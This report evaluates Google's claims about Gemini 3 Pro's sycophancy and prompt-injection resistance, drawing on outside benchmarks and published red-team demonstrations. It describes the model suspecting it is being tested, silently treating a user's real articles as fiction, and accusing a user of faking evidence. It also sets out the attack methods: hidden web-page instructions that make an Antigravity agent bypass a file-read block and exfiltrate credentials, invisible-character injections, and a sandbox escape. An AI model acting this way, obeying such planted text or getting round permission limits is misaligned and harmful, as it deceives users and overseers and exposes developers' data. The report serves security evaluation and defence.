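Mowshowitz thought Gemini 3 Pro's low sycophancy score on Petri was wrong, partly because the same chart showed low evaluation awareness. He argued that anyone who had used the model and read its reasoning would know this was false. If Petri failed to detect evaluation awareness, it might also have failed to detect sycophancy. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and flattered less as a result.

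There is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro often suspects it is being tested. Google's own FSF report includes examples from the model's reasoning. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, found that the model treated her factual articles as fiction while editing them, partly because it did not accept that the date was November 2025. It returned the edits without telling her this. Blair also reported that it often put the chance of being in a simulated environment above 99%. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%.

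Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a similar experience with what he thought was an earlier version. With its search tool off, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence. It was contradicting a user who was right, which is almost the opposite of sycophancy.

Anthropic found in January that Gemini 3 Pro voiced suspicions of being tested notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models. That supports Mowshowitz's view of the change between generations, but not his view that Gemini was more suspicious than Claude. Petri may have undercounted, because it only detects suspicions that a model states, and Gemini users see a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

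Suspicion of being tested would make the score misleading only if the model suspected tests more often during Petri than in ordinary use, and flattered less when it did. Blair's examples count against the first condition, since they come from ordinary work. If the model suspects a test almost everywhere, it should flatter real users less too.

The evidence on the second condition is indirect. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, stated suspicion fell by a median of 47% on Claude models, but most of the models tested showed broadly similar rates of misaligned behaviour before and after. This suggests that stated suspicion was not driving the scores, though Anthropic has no firm evidence about unstated suspicion. Keough's prompts are also fairly obvious tests, and Gemini 3 Pro still scored 3.19 on those demanding praise, so any attempt to hide its sycophancy from testers was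 not very successful.

Evaluation awareness could still have exaggerated the improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody has measured by how much. The simpler explanation for why Petri's results differ from Mowshowitz's assessment is that Petri mostly measured unprompted flattery, while Mowshowitz objected to how easily the model changed its position.

### How far "reduced" holds

The claim of "reduced sycophancy" is probably true for flattery. Keough's test is the only one of these with figures for both Pro models, and it shows a drop too large for most of the problems with his method to undermine. The evidence for holding firm on facts is much weaker, and the Gemini 3 models did slightly worse when users falsely claimed expertise. Nobody has shown a clear improvement in how they respond to delusions.

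The evidence is weaker for Google's other promise, that the model would tell users what they need to hear. A model that does this should not need an extra instruction to stop praising users who demand praise.

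## Did outside tests find Gemini 3 Pro secure against prompt injection?

In outside tests, Gemini 3 Pro was much harder to attack with prompt injections than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supports Google's claim of "increased resistance". It was easier to attack than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a week later. None of the tests suggests that Gemini 3 Pro would resist a persistent attacker.

### The same attacks on both Gemini models

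The best comparison comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition run for Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each model acted as an agent that read messages, worked on code or operated a website. In one scenario, a marketing email contains instructions to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

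Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with attacks succeeding 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. At least one attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, where 16.2% of attempts worked.

Gemini 3 Pro was not included in the competition, but the researchers later tested it and the original models against 2,679 of the competition's attacks. These succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The rates are higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

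The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the bias is too small to explain the improvement. Some of the attacks came from people who had been targeting that model, while nobody had tailored an attack to Gemini 3 Pro. But the researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were originally aimed at Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates on the other 2,310 attacks would still be about 36% and 19%, respectively.

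Opus 4.5 had the same disadvantage, since the set included 44 attacks that had worked on it, but it still did far better than Gemini 3 Pro. Those 44 attacks worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so a skilled attacker could probably succeed against Gemini 3 Pro much more often than the average of 16%.

Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off any filters around their models, so the test fits Google's claim, which was about the model itself. Participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so the rates are poor estimates of everyday risk. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and an attack that fails once may work the next time.

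Google's rival Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic and two other rivals, OpenAI and Meta, but none from Google. However, the participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not easily have singled out Gemini.

### What happens after many attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, so even a small chance of success per attempt soon adds up. Real attempts are not independent, although the simple calculation of the total chance of success assumes they are. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. But a model may be easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times has probably picked a hard one.

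Both effects matter in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which grew out of an earlier contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Gray Swan later selected attacks that had worked on several models and ran them against Opus 4.5 and its rivals. Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.5 system card. The attacks were designed to make a model reveal confidential information, pursue a competing goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action.

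The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. The last column shows what those figures would have been if the attempts had been independent.

| Attempts | Attack success, Opus 4.5 | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The two columns are close after ten attempts. After 100, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded if attempts were independent, but in more than a third of cases every attempt against Opus 4.5 failed.

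The Decoder wrote that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack rates "as high as 92 percent", without saying which model reached that figure or after how many attempts. The figure probably covers more than the chance that a poisoned web page would hijack Gemini. Anthropic published one chart for indirect prompt injection and another that added jailbreaks and direct injection, in which the attacker talks to the model. In its next system card, Anthropic reported a 16.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on indirect injection alone. That is so far below the 63% reported in the press that the press figures almost certainly come from the combined chart, even though Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime.

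Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as meaningfully better than its most capable competitors when only indirect attacks were counted. Anthropic had an interest in publishing that result, but Gray Swan ran the test and kept the scenarios from Anthropic. The result agrees with the later rerun of competition attacks, though this is not fully independent confirmation because Gray Swan was behind both.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to be especially weak when an attacker can adapt during a conversation. In a test of 15 models by the networking company Cisco, the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose by more than 54 percentage points when attackers had several turns instead of one. For Opus 4.5, it rose from about 2% to 11%. These attackers have to read and answer the model's replies, so the test is closer to jailbreaking than to hiding text in an email. The result fits Google's model card, which listed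 both jailbreaks and long conversations as weaknesses.

### How far the best models have moved

By mid-2026, Claude models were doing so well on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks meant to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. Attacks succeeded at least once within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, but it tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

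The chart also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic warned that Gemini's result was not directly comparable, because the test's attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model. The test therefore shows how far the leading model was ahead of Meta's and OpenAI's, but it can't fairly rank Gemini against them.

These rates also can't be compared with the 2025 figures, because the attacks are different and a score of 0% may only mean that the attacker was weak. In November 2025, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario never succeeded against Opus 4.5 when the model operated a computer with extended reasoning turned on. By February, Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios, according to Anthropic.

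Comparing two models within one test is more reliable than comparing them across tests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both using extended reasoning, in 14 computer-use scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven scenarios and against Opus 5 in one. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, but only when a mode that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions was turned on.

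The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, welcomed the fact that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but wrote that preventing it in general is impossible. One reader objected that the paper he had linked to was about jailbreaks, and that models with a different architecture might avoid the problem. That seems a fair objection to "impossible", but it is less help to people using current models, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream.

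### Security flaws in Antigravity

Google released the coding tool Antigravity with Gemini 3, and within about a week the security company PromptArmor had made it leak a developer's credentials. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes the demonstration, in which a developer asks for help with some Oracle software and gives the agent a link to an online guide. The guide contains instructions in print too small to notice. Gemini follows them, collects credentials and pieces of code from the developer's files, and opens a web address that passes the data to the attacker.

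Two default protections failed. Antigravity's settings barred the agent from reading the file that held the credentials, but Gemini opened it another way. The settings also limited the agent's browser to a list of permitted sites, but one of those sites lets anyone record incoming traffic. PromptArmor had accepted the recommended settings, under which the agent decides when to ask a human for approval. The attack needed the browser feature to be on, but PromptArmor found three other ways to extract data without it.

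Google had disclosed the risk. When users first trusted a project, Antigravity showed a warning, quoted by the security company Mindgard, that an agent might take unsafe actions that could "result in data exfiltration or data loss". According to Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, Google also had a public page that listed data theft and the running of malicious code through prompt injection as "known issues" that it was working to fix. It did not pay researchers for reporting them again. PromptArmor said it published without reporting the flaw first because Google already knew about the risk. It also thought the warning was a poor substitute for a fix, because Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background without anyone watching each step.

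Some of the security flaws came from the product, Antigravity, rather than the model. Google had paid $2.4 billion to license the code of another programming tool, Windsurf, and built Antigravity on it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf in May 2025 and found several of them still present in Antigravity. His *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, describes attacks that ran malicious code whether the tool used Gemini 3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching models would therefore not have solved the problem, but requiring human approval for dangerous actions would have helped with either one.

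Rehberger also found a weakness in Gemini itself. Attackers can write instructions in special characters that are invisible on screen but that a model can still read. He found Gemini 3 "exceptional" at following them, and said he had first reported the weakness when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Every product built on Gemini has this weakness unless the developer filters the characters out. Here greater ability makes the model less secure, as it did when Gemini got around the block on the credentials file.

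Researchers found similar flaws in rival products. PromptArmor used a hidden prompt injection to steal files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. VentureBeat reported that the attack worked even with Opus 4.5, the model that did best in Gray Swan's tests. The Hacker News (2026) described another attack, using a flaw that has since been patched, that hid instructions in comments on the code-sharing site GitHub and worked on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

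A demonstration like PromptArmor's proves that an attack can work, but it doesn't show how often it works. PromptArmor did not run the same attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result can't show whether Gemini 3 was an improvement. The Cowork case also makes the result a bad basis for ranking companies. The demonstration does give developers a strong reason to keep valuable credentials away from such agents, whichever model the agents use.

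Pillar Security, another security company, reported in January 2026 that attackers could escape Antigravity's most restrictive mode, which runs commands in an isolated environment and limits network access. Google did patch this flaw, on 28 February, and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team explained in *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”* that the flaw arose because a file-search tool had not checked its input properly. Google could correct this ordinary programming error in the tool's code without making Gemini any better at recognising an attack.

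### Ninth place on the Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, ranked Gemini 3 Pro ninth on its Risk Index soon after the launch. The index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists what they measure:

- whether the model refuses to answer biology questions that could help someone cause harm
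- how well an agent resists attacks, using the Agent Red Teaming benchmark
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- whether pressure can make the model give answers it knows are false
- strategic deception in text-based stories
- harmful actions in text adventure games

Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro did poorly even though it led the Center's rankings for ability with text and images.

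Only the Agent Red Teaming test directly measures security against attackers. The biology test is also relevant if "secure" includes protection against misuse. The other four measure honesty, calibration and behaviour in fiction, which matter for safety but are weak evidence of whether a malicious email can take over an agent. Because the index is a simple average, cutting a model's attack success rate by 30 points would improve its overall score by only 5, and worse results on the overconfidence questions could easily cancel that gain.

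The index also adds less new evidence about security than it seems to, because its only direct test of security comes from the same benchmark that Anthropic used. Ninth place also doesn't refute Google's phrase "our most secure model yet", because that claim compares Gemini 3 only with Google's own earlier models.
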